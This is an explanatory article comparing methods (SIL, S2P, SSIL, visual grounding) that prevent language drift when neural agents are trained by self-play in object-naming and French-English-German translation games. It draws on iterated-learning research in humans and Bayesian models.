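Lu and colleagues deliberately kept the pretraining set tiny. When they added more labelled objects, the agents solved the game completely in the human language, which left no drift to study.

Ten objects with five words each give 50 labelled words, so each of the 25 distinct words appears twice on average. If the ten objects were a random sample, any given word would have about an 11% chance of not appearing, and two or three words would typically be missing.

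In principle, ten objects could be plenty. Lowe and colleagues worked out how few well-chosen examples a person would need in their larger version of the game, which has six properties with ten values each. Nine objects with no values in common would sort the 60 words into ten groups of six, because the six unused words would form the tenth group. Further examples would then show which word in each group matched which value. The smaller game is easier because its word order is fixed. Five objects with no values in common would show every word once, and a learner who knew that each position always describes the same property could write out the whole table of words and values.

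The networks don't begin with that knowledge. If both red objects in the pretraining set are triangles, a network can't tell whether the first word depends on colour or shape. This probably accounts for much of the missing 35%.

The small set puts S2P at a particular disadvantage. Its supervised loss uses the same ten objects throughout training, so the agents can fit those perfectly and still learn nothing from it about the missing words. This supports Lu and colleagues' suspicion that overfitting caused the late instability in S2P's language score. The SIL student trains on the teacher's messages for all 30 interactive objects, which would almost certainly include every value of every property if they were a random sample. S2P also plays the game with those 30 objects, but its training includes no signal for how the sender should name them.

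SIL may therefore do better in this game partly because it has more material to imitate, even though that material is machine-written. The result is good evidence that SIL can get more out of a very small amount of human data. It doesn't show that SIL would beat S2P where human examples are plentiful, and this game can't test that because both agents learn the language when given more examples.

### How long each phase should last

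Lu and colleagues also varied *k*₁ and *k*₂ over a grid. They set *k*₂′ equal to *k*₂ because the receiver can always adjust quickly to the sender in such a simple game. For every value of *k*₂, a medium *k*₁ gave the best results. Both the task score and the language score were poor when *k*₁ was very low or very high.

A high *k*₁ gives the teacher time to drift before it generates the student's training data. In the traced example, 21 then overtakes 22 and the student learns the private word. The task score on new objects also falls, perhaps because a code the pair improvised on 30 objects has fewer regular patterns to extend to the others.

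Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results at a low *k*₁ to imitation repeatedly interrupting the task training. The traced example suggests how this could happen. After only a few steps of play, the teacher might still assign 48% to 17 and 43% to 18 for the fourth word. Greedy sampling would then pick 17, and imitation would make the student more confident in its original mistake. The teacher has to train until the better word becomes the most probable one, or its progress towards that word is lost.

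Imitation also needs enough steps. If *k*₂ is too low, the student picks up little of what the teacher learned, and the next generation starts almost where the last one did because the algorithm discards the teacher after imitation. With greedy messages, scores stayed high even at the longest imitation phases tested, although Lu and colleagues had expected a very high *k*₂ to do harm, because a student that copies its teacher perfectly should also copy the drift.

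The best settings differ a lot between tasks. In the object-naming game, each generation had 1,000 steps of task training and 800 of imitation and receiver adaptation, so the latter two made up 44% of the updates. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues used 4,000 steps of task training (*k*₁), 200 of imitation (*k*₂) and 300 of receiver adaptation (*k*₂′), so their share was only 11%.

The range of settings that work well is reportedly large, so tuning shouldn't have to be very exact. But someone still has to find that range for each new task, and the reward is a poor guide because agents can score perfectly on the training objects whether or not their language has drifted. Choosing *k*₁ therefore takes a separate check on the language, such as comparing it with a held-back set of human messages, even though SIL can do without human data during training.

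## How well do the methods work in the translation game?

In the translation game, SIL and S2P both raise the task score by about 12 BLEU points and keep the English intact. Plain self-play raises it nearly as much but ruins the English. SIL scores about one point higher than well-tuned S2P on the task and about the same on English. These results come from one research group, and SIL showed no benefit in a later reproduction of the game.

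### How the game works

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed the game so that they could measure drift precisely. The sender reads a French sentence and writes a message, which at first is an English translation. The receiver sees only the message and translates it into German. Only the German counts. The receiver trains by cross-entropy on the correct German sentence, and the sender's reward is

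*R* = log *p*(correct German | message)

where *p* is the probability that the receiver gives to the correct sentence. The dataset also has a human English translation of every French sentence, but the agents never train on it during the game. The researchers keep it as an answer key for the sender's messages. Bargaining and navigation games have no such key, because nobody can say exactly what an agent should have written at a given moment.

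A pair of agents trained by Lee and colleagues shows why the key is useful. For a French sentence about a child sitting on a rock, the sender wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". The receiver turned this into a German sentence that matched the reference word for word. In 35 test sentences whose English version contained "child", the sender wrote "punk" 15 times. Nothing in the training data links the two words, so the agents must have formed this private convention while playing.

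The agents pretrain on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks, with French-English pairs for the sender and English-German pairs for the receiver. They then play the game with captions from Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs, each with the same caption in several languages. Lu and colleagues, who used the same game to test SIL, measured how much the switch from talks to captions hurts performance. On Multi30k, their pretrained receiver scored 20.12 BLEU when it translated human English, but 15.68 when it translated the sender's English. Self-play can therefore improve the German by helping the agents learn the language of captions and adapt to each other's mistakes.

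Both agents are small networks that read and write one word or word piece at a time. Each has a single recurrent layer of 256 units for reading, another for writing, and an attention mechanism that lets it look back at particular parts of the input as it writes. Common words are kept whole and rare words are split into pieces, so the sender can mistakenly produce strings that aren't words.

The reward also doesn't depend on message length, so it doesn't train the sender to end its messages. Lee and colleagues found that their senders kept repeating the same word. Long messages get a low BLEU score regardless of their other faults, so they limited each message to the length of the French sentence.

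### Four measures

German BLEU is the task score. For the language score, Lu and colleagues used three measures:

- English BLEU compares the sender's messages with the human English captions.
- NLL, from a language model trained on MS COCO captions, serves as the test of grammar.
- Image retrieval tests meaning. A separately trained network reads the message and tries to pick out the right photograph from among 20.

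The retrieval test is a rough measure because its scores leave little room to detect a moderate loss of meaning. With the pretrained sender's messages, the network picked the right photograph only 21.9% of the time, while guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

### Rewarding good English directly

Lee and colleagues countered the drift by adding two terms to the sender's reward:

*R* = log *p*(correct German | message) + β₁ log *p*(message) + β₂ log *p*(photograph | message)

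The second term comes from a language model and rewards messages that look like ordinary English. The third comes from a network that matches captions with images, and it rewards messages that fit the photograph. Lee and colleagues call this visual grounding, because it ties the words to something outside the game. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts.

They averaged the trained versions over three runs. The language model here had learned from Wikipedia text and two sets of image captions.

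| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained pair | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Frozen sender | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Self-play on task reward | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| With image term | 26.23 | 14.20 |
| With language-model term | 27.67 | 23.60 |
| With both terms | 28.08 | 24.75 |

The language-model term contributes most to the quality of the sender's English. But when used alone, it makes the sender favour common words over detail. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the sender with only this term wrote "a old man in a jacket", which is more probable English but leaves out the colour. Adding the image term brought the colour back.

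The language model's training text also affected the scores. With a language model trained only on MS COCO captions, the version with both terms scored 26.24 on English, less than a point below the pretrained sender, and 27.86 on German.

The German translations improved along with the English ones, so protecting the English from drift didn't hurt the agents' performance on the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints leave the agents with a smaller and more stable set of possible languages. For comparison, a network of the same size that translated French directly into German scored 30.73.

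The remedy needs a photograph for every sentence and works best with a language model trained on similar text. Most tasks have neither, so Lu and colleagues looked for a method that needs only the game and a pretrained model.

### SIL, S2P and plain self-play compared

Lu and colleagues trained their senders with the Gumbel method instead of REINFORCE and averaged each result over five runs. They took the scores from the point in training where German BLEU was highest. Their table lists SIL under its older name, NIL.

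| Method | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL (lower is better) | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained pair | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Frozen sender | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Plain self-play | 27.11 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Plain self-play, limited length | 26.94 | 23.41 | 5.04 | 18.9% |
| S2P, α = 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| S2P, α = 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
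| S2P, α = 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| SIL | 28.29 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

Plain self-play raises the German score by 11.4 points but cuts the English score by about half. The NLL values are so small that they must be averages per word piece. The caption model would then give a typical piece of the sender's English a probability of about 1 in 12 after pretraining and about 1 in 200 after plain self-play.

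Much of the fall in English BLEU comes from padding. Limiting message length recovers 8.9 of the 14.9 points lost, and most of the loss in image retrieval. But the NLL hardly improves, so the shorter messages still contain very odd English.

With SIL, the German score rises by 12.6 points and the English score doesn't change. NLL improves while image retrieval stays the same, so the sender writes more typical captions but not more accurate ones. Part of the improvement in NLL may be a change of style, because the scoring language model was trained on captions and a SIL student trains only on captions, while S2P keeps training on the English of TED talks.

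The paper's text and table disagree in places. Plain self-play loses 10.2 points in English according to the text, but 14.9 according to the scores in the table. The frozen sender gains 5.3 points in German according to the text and 6.3 according to the table's scores, which is slightly less than half of plain self-play's gain in the first case and slightly more than half in the second. The table is the better source because it gives the scores themselves and when in training they were taken. The paper also gives two values for the Gumbel temperature, 5 in the description of the training and 0.5 above the table.

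SIL scores 0.94 points higher than S2P at α = 1 on German, while S2P scores 0.33 points higher on English and two percentage points higher on image retrieval. The German scores varied by less than 0.2 between runs, so SIL's lead there is probably not luck, but it is small compared with the 11.7 points that S2P gained over the pretrained pair. The stronger argument for SIL in this experiment is that it reached its scores without using the human translations again after pretraining.

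SIL's margin over the visual remedy is also modest. Of the versions Lee and colleagues tested, Lu and colleagues quote the one with the highest German score, which lost 2.4 points of English. The version with the COCO language model lost only 0.9 points and scored 0.4 below SIL on German. The two teams used different pretrained models and training methods, so gaps this small are weak evidence that one method is better.

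### How much weight to give the human data

Lu and colleagues argue that S2P has to trade the task score (German) against the language score (English), while SIL does well on both. Their results show this trade-off only at high values of α, the weight on the supervised loss. Raising α from 0.1 to 1 increased the English score by 10.6 points and lowered the German score by 0.08, which is less than the variation between runs. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased the English score by another 1.1 points but lowered the German score by 2.7.

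This pattern makes sense if the reward depends little on the wording, because a moderate pull towards English then does not lower the reward. A stronger pull also hinders useful changes, such as learning words that are common in captions but rare in talks.

Even so, tuning α probably wouldn't bring S2P level with SIL on German. The score barely changes as α rises from 0, which is plain self-play, to 1, and it falls at higher values. Lu and colleagues assume that the fixed pretraining data limits S2P's performance. This is reasonable, since the data comes from a different kind of text, but they didn't test it by training S2P on human captions.

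The comparison also depends on when training stops. Each method's scores come from the point in training where it did best on the task, so they don't reflect later changes in its English. In longer runs, S2P's English collapsed.

### What the messages look like

The samples Lu and colleagues printed vary more in quality than the averages suggest. In one human caption, two men "compete in a boxing match". The pretrained sender produced "fight in a headaching game". After plain self-play, this became "cfighting in a acacgame", followed by a row of full stops. S2P produced "fighting in a kind of a kind" and SIL "fighting in a game". Only SIL's version reads naturally, although it omits the boxing.

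Every method fails on rare words. A human described a child "eating a blue, heart shaped lollipop". The S2P sender wrote "eating a blue of the kind of hearts", and the SIL sender wrote "eating a blue datadof the datadof the datad" and continued in the same way.

SIL uses some form of "data" in place of a missing word in five of the 20 further examples in the paper's appendix, so "datad" isn't a one-off. A rock wall becomes a "datawall", and a man cooking burgers is "doing the datadon a black barbecue". S2P uses "kind" as a filler, also in five of the 20. For the man on the rock wall, it wrote "a man 's being a kind of a kind of a kind". These fillers replace so many different things that the receiver can't learn much from them, so the sender seems to use them out of habit rather than as a code. They barely affect BLEU, which averages over all the captions, but a person would notice them at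 once.

In other examples, playing the game improves the translations. The pretrained sender described men on a bus in "black uniforms", and all three trained senders corrected the colour to blue. The pretrained sender also described a smiling man in a green jacket as "a green man in the green man", which SIL changed to "a man in the green jacket smiles". Some new errors are harder to spot. The pretrained sender described a woman playing "her violin", but all three trained senders wrote "his violin". French uses the same word for "his" and "her" here, so the sender has to infer the gender from the rest of the sentence.

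### What people preferred

Lu and colleagues also asked 22 people to compare the captions. For each of 1,013 French captions, they collected five English versions: the human one and those from the pretrained sender, plain self-play, S2P and SIL. In each comparison, a participant saw two of the five and chose the better one. In 315 comparisons, participants also saw the French, so they could judge accuracy as well as fluency. In another 638, they saw only the English.

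| Comparison | French shown | English only |
|---|---|---|
| SIL preferred to plain self-play | 88% | 86% |
| SIL preferred to S2P | 63% (*p* = 0.15) | 62% (*p* = 0.06) |
| SIL preferred to pretrained | 60% (*p* = 0.21) | 41% (*p* = 0.08) |
| S2P preferred to pretrained | 60% (*p* = 0.18) | 31% (*p* < 0.01) |

In both tests, people clearly preferred every other version to plain self-play's. They clearly preferred the human captions overall, though when they could see the French, they still chose SIL's version over the human one 22% of the time.

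People who saw only the English preferred the pretrained sender to S2P, and this was the only statistically significant difference among SIL, S2P and the pretrained sender. Lu and colleagues call the ranking of the three inconclusive. The test was too small to settle it, since five versions make ten pairings and each pairing had only about 31 comparisons with the French and 64 without. Distinguishing a 60% preference from chance would take roughly 100 comparisons.

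People still leaned towards the trained senders when they could check the meaning and towards the pretrained sender when they couldn't. Lu and colleagues say this is because the pretrained sender writes grammatical sentences that translate the French badly, while the game teaches the agents to translate captions. If so, both methods give up some fluency for accuracy.

The automatic scores differ from the human judgments. SIL's English has a better NLL than the pretrained sender's, yet people who judged the English alone tended to prefer the pretrained version. SIL did not improve retrieval accuracy, yet people who also saw the French leaned towards SIL's translations. Neither preference is firm, but together they are a reason to give little weight to small differences on any of the four measures.

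### A later reproduction

In *Countering Language Drift with KL Regularization* (2022), Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues rebuilt the game with the same two datasets and ran each method five times for 40,000 steps. They mainly wanted to test a KL penalty, but they also repeated the earlier methods. Plain self-play drifted much less than in the previous papers and still did fairly well on the task. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the problem of drift.

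Their pretrained agents scored higher at the start, probably because of better pretraining and data preparation. This may explain part of the difference, since a sender with better English gives the receiver fewer mistakes to adapt to. The earlier results also varied widely. With the same limit on message length, plain self-play lowered the English score by 14.8 points in Lee and colleagues' experiment and by 6.0 in Lu and colleagues'. That gap is far larger than the one between SIL and S2P.

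Noukhovitch and colleagues found that S2P greatly reduced drift but lowered the task score. Their results with SIL were negative. This may be because SIL, which has three phase lengths to set, needs careful tuning, or because their version differed from the original in some important way. Either way, only the original experiments support the one-point lead.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also questioned what the game measures. English BLEU tests only the sender, which is appropriate if people will read its messages. A flight-booking system mainly has to understand what people write, so its developers would keep the receiver. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore gave human English captions to the trained receivers and scored their German translations. In general, the receivers hadn't drifted under any method, and those from plain self-play did better than those trained with a frozen sender. The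 self-play receivers had learned their partner's English without forgetting human English. Receivers can drift in other tasks, however. In the image game of Lowe and colleagues, most rounds of self-play made the receiver worse at understanding human captions.

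## Why would teaching a new learner remove private conventions?

A new learner sees only a sample of a language and has to infer the rest. It can learn patterns that follow a rule, or that it already expects, from a few examples. It has to learn irregular patterns one example at a time, and misses many of them. SIL relies on this difference to keep English and drop the private conventions that a teacher forms in self-play. The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve, but that research supports it only in part. Passing a language to new learners removes exceptions, but it favours human usage only if the learners already favour that usage.

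### Why rules survive and exceptions don't

People learn their language from others who learned it the same way, a process linguists call iterated learning. Kirby (2001), in *Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure*, simulated this process on a computer. His agents started with an unstructured system of signals. Although the model had no natural selection and the agents gained nothing by communicating well, the language changed a great deal as it was handed on.

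Other researchers built similar simulations with very different learners, from neural networks to programs that write explicit grammars. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reports that the results were much the same, with random pairings of signals and meanings giving way to compositional languages, in which parts of a signal stand for parts of its meaning.

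The usual explanation is the learning bottleneck. Kirby's example is "cyan pentagon", a phrase that never occurred in the books Google had indexed. Anyone who knows both words understands it anyway. If cyan pentagons had their own unrelated name, each generation would have to hear that name or lose it.

Parts of a language that follow a pattern are much more likely to survive repeated teaching than labels that fit no pattern. Suppose a language describes 27 pictures, which combine three colours, three shapes and three movements, and each learner sees 14 of them with their labels. A label that fits no pattern has a 52% chance of being shown to a given learner, and about a 1 in 700 chance of being shown to ten learners in a row. But a syllable that means "red" occurs in nine labels, and a learner would miss all nine only about once in 6,500 times, so the syllable survives ten generations almost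 every time.

In the simulations, showing learners less of the language made it become compositional faster, up to a limit.

Exceptions can survive if they are common enough. If each learner had a 99% chance of seeing the odd label, it would last ten generations about 90% of the time. Smith (2024), in a talk on this research, also linked irregularity within languages to high frequency. In SIL, agents can form a private convention around a common word. A student would see that convention in almost every batch of messages, so this kind of bottleneck would do little to remove it.

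### Chains of people

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran the process with human learners. Participants studied an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures of coloured shapes in motion. The first participant in each chain learned random labels for about half the pictures and then labelled all of them. The next participant learned from about half of those answers, and so on for ten participants. Participants believed they were copying the alien language, and none guessed that it was being passed along a chain.

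In all four chains the language became easier to learn. Some of the later participants reproduced every label correctly, including those they had never seen. But the languages had shrunk from 27 different labels to between two and five. In one, "tuge" meant anything moving horizontally, "poi" meant anything spiralling, and bouncing objects had names that depended on their shape. It used the same word for a red square and a blue square that moved the same way.

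The researchers then repeated the experiment with one change. Whenever a participant used the same label for several pictures, they kept only one of those pictures in the next person's training set. After ten generations the languages had between 12 and 23 different labels, and they had again become more regular. In one chain, "ne" meant black, "ki" triangle and "plo" bouncing, so a bouncing black triangle was "nekiplo". A few exceptions remained, such as "renana" for a bouncing red circle in one ninth-generation language.

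Kirby and colleagues describe the filter as a stand-in for the need to communicate. In SIL, the teacher's task training creates that need, because a teacher that used one word for two colours would lose reward. Without the task, imitation would probably simplify the language too much, as in the first experiment. Training on the task alone produces drift.

Drawing games offer a closer human parallel to drift. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) reviews studies in which one person draws a concept and another guesses it. When the same two people play repeatedly, their detailed drawings shrink to simple symbols that only the two of them understand. When each drawing passes to a newcomer instead, the drawings become more complex and look more like the things they depict. In groups of eight who keep changing partners, the drawings also end up simple,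 but outsiders find them easier to understand than the pairs' drawings.

Self-play resembles the repeated pairs, and SIL brings in something like a newcomer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a drawing of a dog looks like a dog, so a newcomer can recognise it without any training. The word "dog" doesn't resemble the animal, so a newcomer can correct a drifted word only if they already know what it should mean.

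### A regular code can still be private

The bottleneck favours codes that follow rules, but many private codes also follow rules. If a pair of agents swaps "red" and "blue" everywhere, their language is exactly as regular as the original, and a learner with no knowledge of English would find the two equally easy to learn. In the object-naming game with five properties of five values each, there are 120 ways to shuffle the five words within each property. This gives 120⁵, or about 25 billion, equally regular codes, and only one of them is the human code.

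Earlier experiments with new learners created structure rather than preserving it. In Ren and colleagues' neural iterated learning, new agents started from random weights, and their languages became more regular over the generations. Li and Bowling had also started new learners from scratch in *Ease-of-teaching and language structure from emergent communication* (2019). Lu and colleagues cite both as evidence that the bottleneck encourages compositional languages. Neither experiment required a particular language, so any of the 25 billion codes would have counted as a success.

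SIL has to preserve human language specifically. Results from agents trained from scratch support the claim that imitation removes irregular habits, but they can't explain why a SIL student would prefer "red" to an equally regular substitute. To prefer "red", the student must start with a preference for human words.

### A chain of Bayesian learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically what such preferences do to a chain. Each learner starts with a prior, *P*(*h*), the probability it gives to each possible language *h* before seeing any data. After seeing the messages *d*, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

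*P*(*h*|*d*) = *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

The result is the posterior. The learner samples a language from it, so a language with a posterior probability of 31% has a 31% chance of being chosen. The learner then speaks that language to the next learner, who has the same prior.

After enough generations, the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever the first speaker spoke. To see why, suppose the speakers of one generation already hold each language with its prior probability. Their messages then occur with overall probability *P*(*d*), and the next learner adopts *h* with probability

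Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ *P*(*d*|*h*) *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

where the sums run over all possible messages. The prior therefore reproduces itself. Any other starting point moves towards it, provided learners have some chance of getting from any language to any other. The first speaker influences the chain once, while the prior influences it at every step.

Suppose a word has two possible uses, a human convention with a prior of 0.9 and a private one with a prior of 0.1, and the first speaker uses the private one. Each learner sees one example, which matches the speaker's convention 80% of the time and the other convention 20% of the time.

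If the example matches the private convention, the learner's posterior for it is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

If the example happens to match the human convention, the posterior for the private one is only 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. The private convention therefore survives its first transmission with probability

0.8 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.03 ≈ 0.25

The same calculation for a speaker of the human convention gives an 8% chance that the learner switches to the private one. Repeating these steps gives the chance that a learner uses the private convention:

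| Transmissions | First speaker uses the private convention | First speaker uses the human convention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 13% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

After three transmissions, the two chains are almost the same. Both settle at 90% human and 10% private, so the private convention becomes rare but never disappears, and a chain that started fully human gets slightly worse.

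Experiments fit the general prediction. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn mathematical relationships from one another's answers, and the chains converged on the kind of relationship people expect. Chazelle and Wang describe a chain in which people reproduced a cloud of points from memory. The points began along a falling line and lay along a rising one after nine transmissions. In their review, Kirby and colleagues report a case that is more encouraging for SIL. When researchers started chains of zebra finches with an abnormal song, the pupils' expectations quickly returned it to the normal song of wild birds as it passed from tutor to pupil.

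### How much the learner sees

For learners who sample, seeing more data changes how fast the chain settles but not where it settles. With ten examples per generation instead of one, the private convention in the worked example would survive a transmission 93% of the time. After nine generations, a learner would still have a 54% chance of using it, though that chance would eventually fall to 10%.

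This seems to leave no role for the bottleneck, which mattered a great deal in the simulations. Kirby and colleagues trace the disagreement to the assumption that learners sample a language from the posterior. If each learner instead picks the language with the highest posterior, the chain tends to exaggerate the prior, most strongly when learners see little data. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. Learners that pick the most probable language are therefore probably the better guide to SIL.

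In the worked example, a learner that always picks the likeliest language never adopts the private convention after seeing one example, because the convention's posterior probability is at most 0.31. The convention disappears in a single transmission and doesn't come back. With two examples, the learner adopts it if both are private, which happens 64% of the time. With ten, it adopts it 97% of the time. This kind of learner therefore filters out private conventions well only when it sees few examples.

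The prior also has to be strong enough to outweigh a single private example. If the human convention had a prior of 0.7 instead of 0.9, it would not be. The learner would then follow whatever example it saw, and the chain would end up using each convention half the time, just as it would with no preference for human usage.

### When the prior comes from pretraining

A SIL student has no explicit prior, but pretraining can play the same role. Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before it adopts a language. The prior can reflect anything that makes some languages easier to adopt, including experience from elsewhere. A student that has read "red" in thousands of suitable contexts should need many messages before it accepts a different word, but it might need only a few to replace a word it has rarely read.

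This fits the behaviour of SIL's senders in the translation game. They kept common words and sentence patterns, but replaced rare words with strings such as "datad". Lu and colleagues describe this as remaining drift, but poor pretraining on those words could also explain it, since the pretrained sender handled them badly too.

The comparison between SIL and a Bayesian chain fails in several ways. For example, SIL's networks aren't perfect Bayesian learners. Griffiths and Kalish would consider this a minor problem if the networks' learning came close to Bayesian inference, but nobody has checked whether it does.

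A bigger difference is that the theorem assumes every learner has the same prior. A SIL student starts from the previous student's weights, so its prior changes each generation. Suppose each student's posterior becomes the next student's prior, and three students in a row see one private example each. The probability of the private convention would rise from 0.10 to 0.31, then 0.64, then 0.88. With a fixed prior, each learner would start again from 0.10. Pretraining therefore protects the first SIL student more reliably than later ones.

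Starting every student from the pretrained model would keep the prior fixed, but the theorem implies that the chain would move towards that prior in everything. It would therefore also tend to lose the useful habits that teachers learned from the task. This may partly explain why the task score levelled off when Lu and colleagues tried this approach.

Another way to keep a chain near its first language is to lengthen the training sessions, as Chazelle and Wang proposed. In their proof, it is enough for the learner in generation *t* to see

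*m* = (4 / *d*²) ln[*n t* / (*f p*)]

examples. Here *n* is the number of possible languages, *p* is the prior probability of the first language, and *d* measures how far that language is from its nearest rival. The chance that any given learner ends up with the wrong language is then at most *f*. In the worked example, *d*² is 0.36. If the chain starts with the human convention and *f* is 5%, the first learner needs 43 examples, the tenth 68 and the hundredth 94.

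However, the theorem applies to whatever language comes first. If the chain began with the private convention, giving the first learner 67 examples and increasing the number at the same slow rate would preserve that convention just as well. The proof is about faithful copying, while the bottleneck removes private conventions by making copying less faithful. SIL needs some of both, because its students have to keep English and the useful things the teacher learned from the task but lose the teacher's private conventions. Neither theory gives the right amount of imitation for this, because neither includes a teacher that trains on a task between generations.

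### Tests of the mechanism

In one of three tests that bear on how SIL works, Lu and colleagues compared each teacher in the translation game with the student that had just imitated it. They scored the English of both with a language model, and the student's usually had the better NLL. In the text they call the improvement consistent, but in the plot's caption they claim it only for the majority of generations.

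The student's English may be better than its teacher's because imitation filters out private conventions, or merely because the student's weights changed less. The student starts from weights that haven't been through the latest round of self-play, and it takes 200 steps of imitation after the teacher has taken 4,000 steps of task training. Even if it copied good and bad habits equally, it would stop partway to matching the teacher and still have better English.

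Moving less can't easily explain the whole result, though. If each student picked up even a tenth of its teacher's drift, the damage would build up over generations. Yet SIL ended with the same English score it started with, and its German score rose more than in plain self-play. The students seem to have kept more of the useful changes than of the harmful ones, although Lu and colleagues didn't measure the two separately for each generation.

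Another test suggests where this selection might come from. In the object-naming game, long imitation did no harm when the student learned from the teacher's greedy messages. But when Lu and colleagues had the student match the teacher's full probabilities instead, by minimising the KL divergence between their distributions, a long imitation phase lowered the language score.

An invented example shows why learning from a teacher's full probabilities might differ from learning from its greedy messages. Suppose the sender gives a private word 5% probability, and each round of task training adds ten percentage points. If each student copies the full probabilities perfectly, it passes on 15%, then 25%, and after five generations the private word is the most likely choice at 55%. Greedy messages use only the teacher's most likely word, so a teacher that gives the private word 15% writes only the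 human word. The student therefore learns to use the human word even more often, and the private word's probability falls back to near zero before the next round of task training.

Lu and colleagues interpret the result as support for the learning bottleneck, since full probabilities give the student more information about the teacher than single words do. That is reasonable, but it locates the bottleneck in the greedy choice of words rather than in the limit on imitation steps, which they had introduced to stop the student from memorising the teacher's data. With greedy messages, that limit made no difference in this game, which suggests that greedy word choice filtered out most of the private conventions.

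If so, SIL may not need a new learner. A single model could alternate between playing the game and training on its own greedy messages, which would also suppress private words before they became dominant. Lu and colleagues point out that SIL's imitation phase resembles self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself. In some earlier work on text generation and image classification, the student did better than its teacher. Lu and colleagues don't report a comparison between SIL and a single self-training model, so we don't know how much the separate student contributes. The test of greedy messages also comes only from the object-naming game, whose language is much simpler than English.

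For the remaining test, Lu and colleagues returned to translation and stopped SIL after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, letting the agents continue with plain self-play. Each time, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the task score kept rising. If the step counts refer to task training, the agents had been through 5, 10 or 15 generations when SIL stopped.

Drift returned when SIL was stopped, even after long training, so Lu and colleagues conclude that an unstable starting point isn't its only cause. The test also rules out the possibility that enough generations of SIL would give a pair of agents a language that resists drift. SIL apparently has to keep removing private conventions as they form, much as the prior in a Bayesian chain acts only when a new learner enters. But stopping SIL removes the student, the greedy messages and the interruptions to self-play all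 at once, so this test can't show which of them had been limiting the drift.

### Simpler English or human English?

Even if teaching a new learner removes private conventions, it might also remove irregular parts of the human language. Human languages are full of exceptions, such as "went" instead of "goed", and a bottleneck works against these as well as private ones. Lu and colleagues write that because natural language isn't fully compositional, iterated learning might favour a new and more regular language over the original.

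Pretraining should protect common exceptions because a student has read them many times. To check for wider changes, Lu and colleagues compared how often each word and part of speech occurred in the senders' English and in human captions. They report that SIL preserved these frequencies, while plain self-play produced far too many full stops. Such counts would have clearly shown a collapse like the one in the first laboratory experiment, where 27 labels shrank to a handful. They are much less likely to show a smaller loss, such as when the SIL sender described a boxing match as "fighting in a game".

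## Where does each method break down, and does combining them help?

In long training runs, the English of agents trained with S2P eventually collapses, and SIL's sender gets worse at predicting human translations. Supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL), which trains the SIL teacher with the S2P loss, avoids the collapse and partly corrects the sender's decline. Lu and colleagues found this in a follow-up paper by running each method in the translation game for 200,000 steps with five random seeds. They reported the scores only as curves, so the methods are easier to rank than to compare exactly.

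### S2P's late collapse

For about 150,000 steps, S2P improves the German while maintaining the English. Then the English score drops suddenly, a drop Lu and colleagues call reproducible. S2P's German score stays similar to SIL's, so a developer who watched only the task score would get little warning.

Shorter experiments would miss the collapse. Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the game but stopped after 40,000 steps, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the collapse.

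Lu and colleagues found that raising α, the weight on the human data, delayed the collapse but lowered the German score. They write in the main text that a larger α only delays the collapse, but in an appendix caption that it "might delay or remove" it. Stopping early would be simpler, but it requires checking the English against human translations during training.

### Fluent English and human English

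SIL's weakness appears in its RealNLL. To measure this, Lu and colleagues gave the trained sender French captions and calculated the negative log-likelihood it assigned to the human English translations. A low RealNLL means that the sender gives high probability to the sentences people write. Ordinary NLL instead uses a separate language model to score the sender's own sentences.

To see how the two can disagree, suppose human translators of a French caption write "a man in a red jacket" half the time and "a man in a red coat" the other half. A narrow sender writes "jacket" 99% of the time, and a varied sender uses each word half the time. The separate language model gives "jacket" a probability of 0.3 at this point in the sentence and "coat" 0.1. For this one word, the average scores are:

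| Sender | NLL (lower is better) | RealNLL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1.21 | 2.31 |
| Varied | 1.75 | 0.69 |

The narrow sender has the better NLL because it nearly always picks the more common word. Its RealNLL is worse because each "coat" in the human text adds 4.6 to the total before averaging. Someone who read only its messages would find nothing wrong with them.

SIL had a much higher RealNLL than S2P, and Lu and colleagues attribute this to SIL never reusing the human data. Greedy sampling probably contributes too. The student trains only on the teacher's most probable word, so a good human synonym ranked second disappears from the training data just as a private word does.

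The choice of test sentences doesn't explain SIL's worse result. S2P gave the human captions used for testing a higher probability than SIL did, even though SIL's students train on that kind of text and S2P's human data came from TED talks.

### How SSIL combines the two methods

SSIL keeps SIL's cycle and changes only the teacher's loss. In the table, *L*(supervised) is the cross-entropy on the human pretraining data, and *L*(imitation) is the cross-entropy on the teacher's messages.

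| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Plain self-play | *L*(interactive) |
| S2P | *L*(interactive) + α *L*(supervised) |
| SIL teacher | *L*(interactive) |
| SIL student | *L*(imitation) |
| SSIL teacher | *L*(interactive) + α *L*(supervised) |
| SSIL student | *L*(imitation) |

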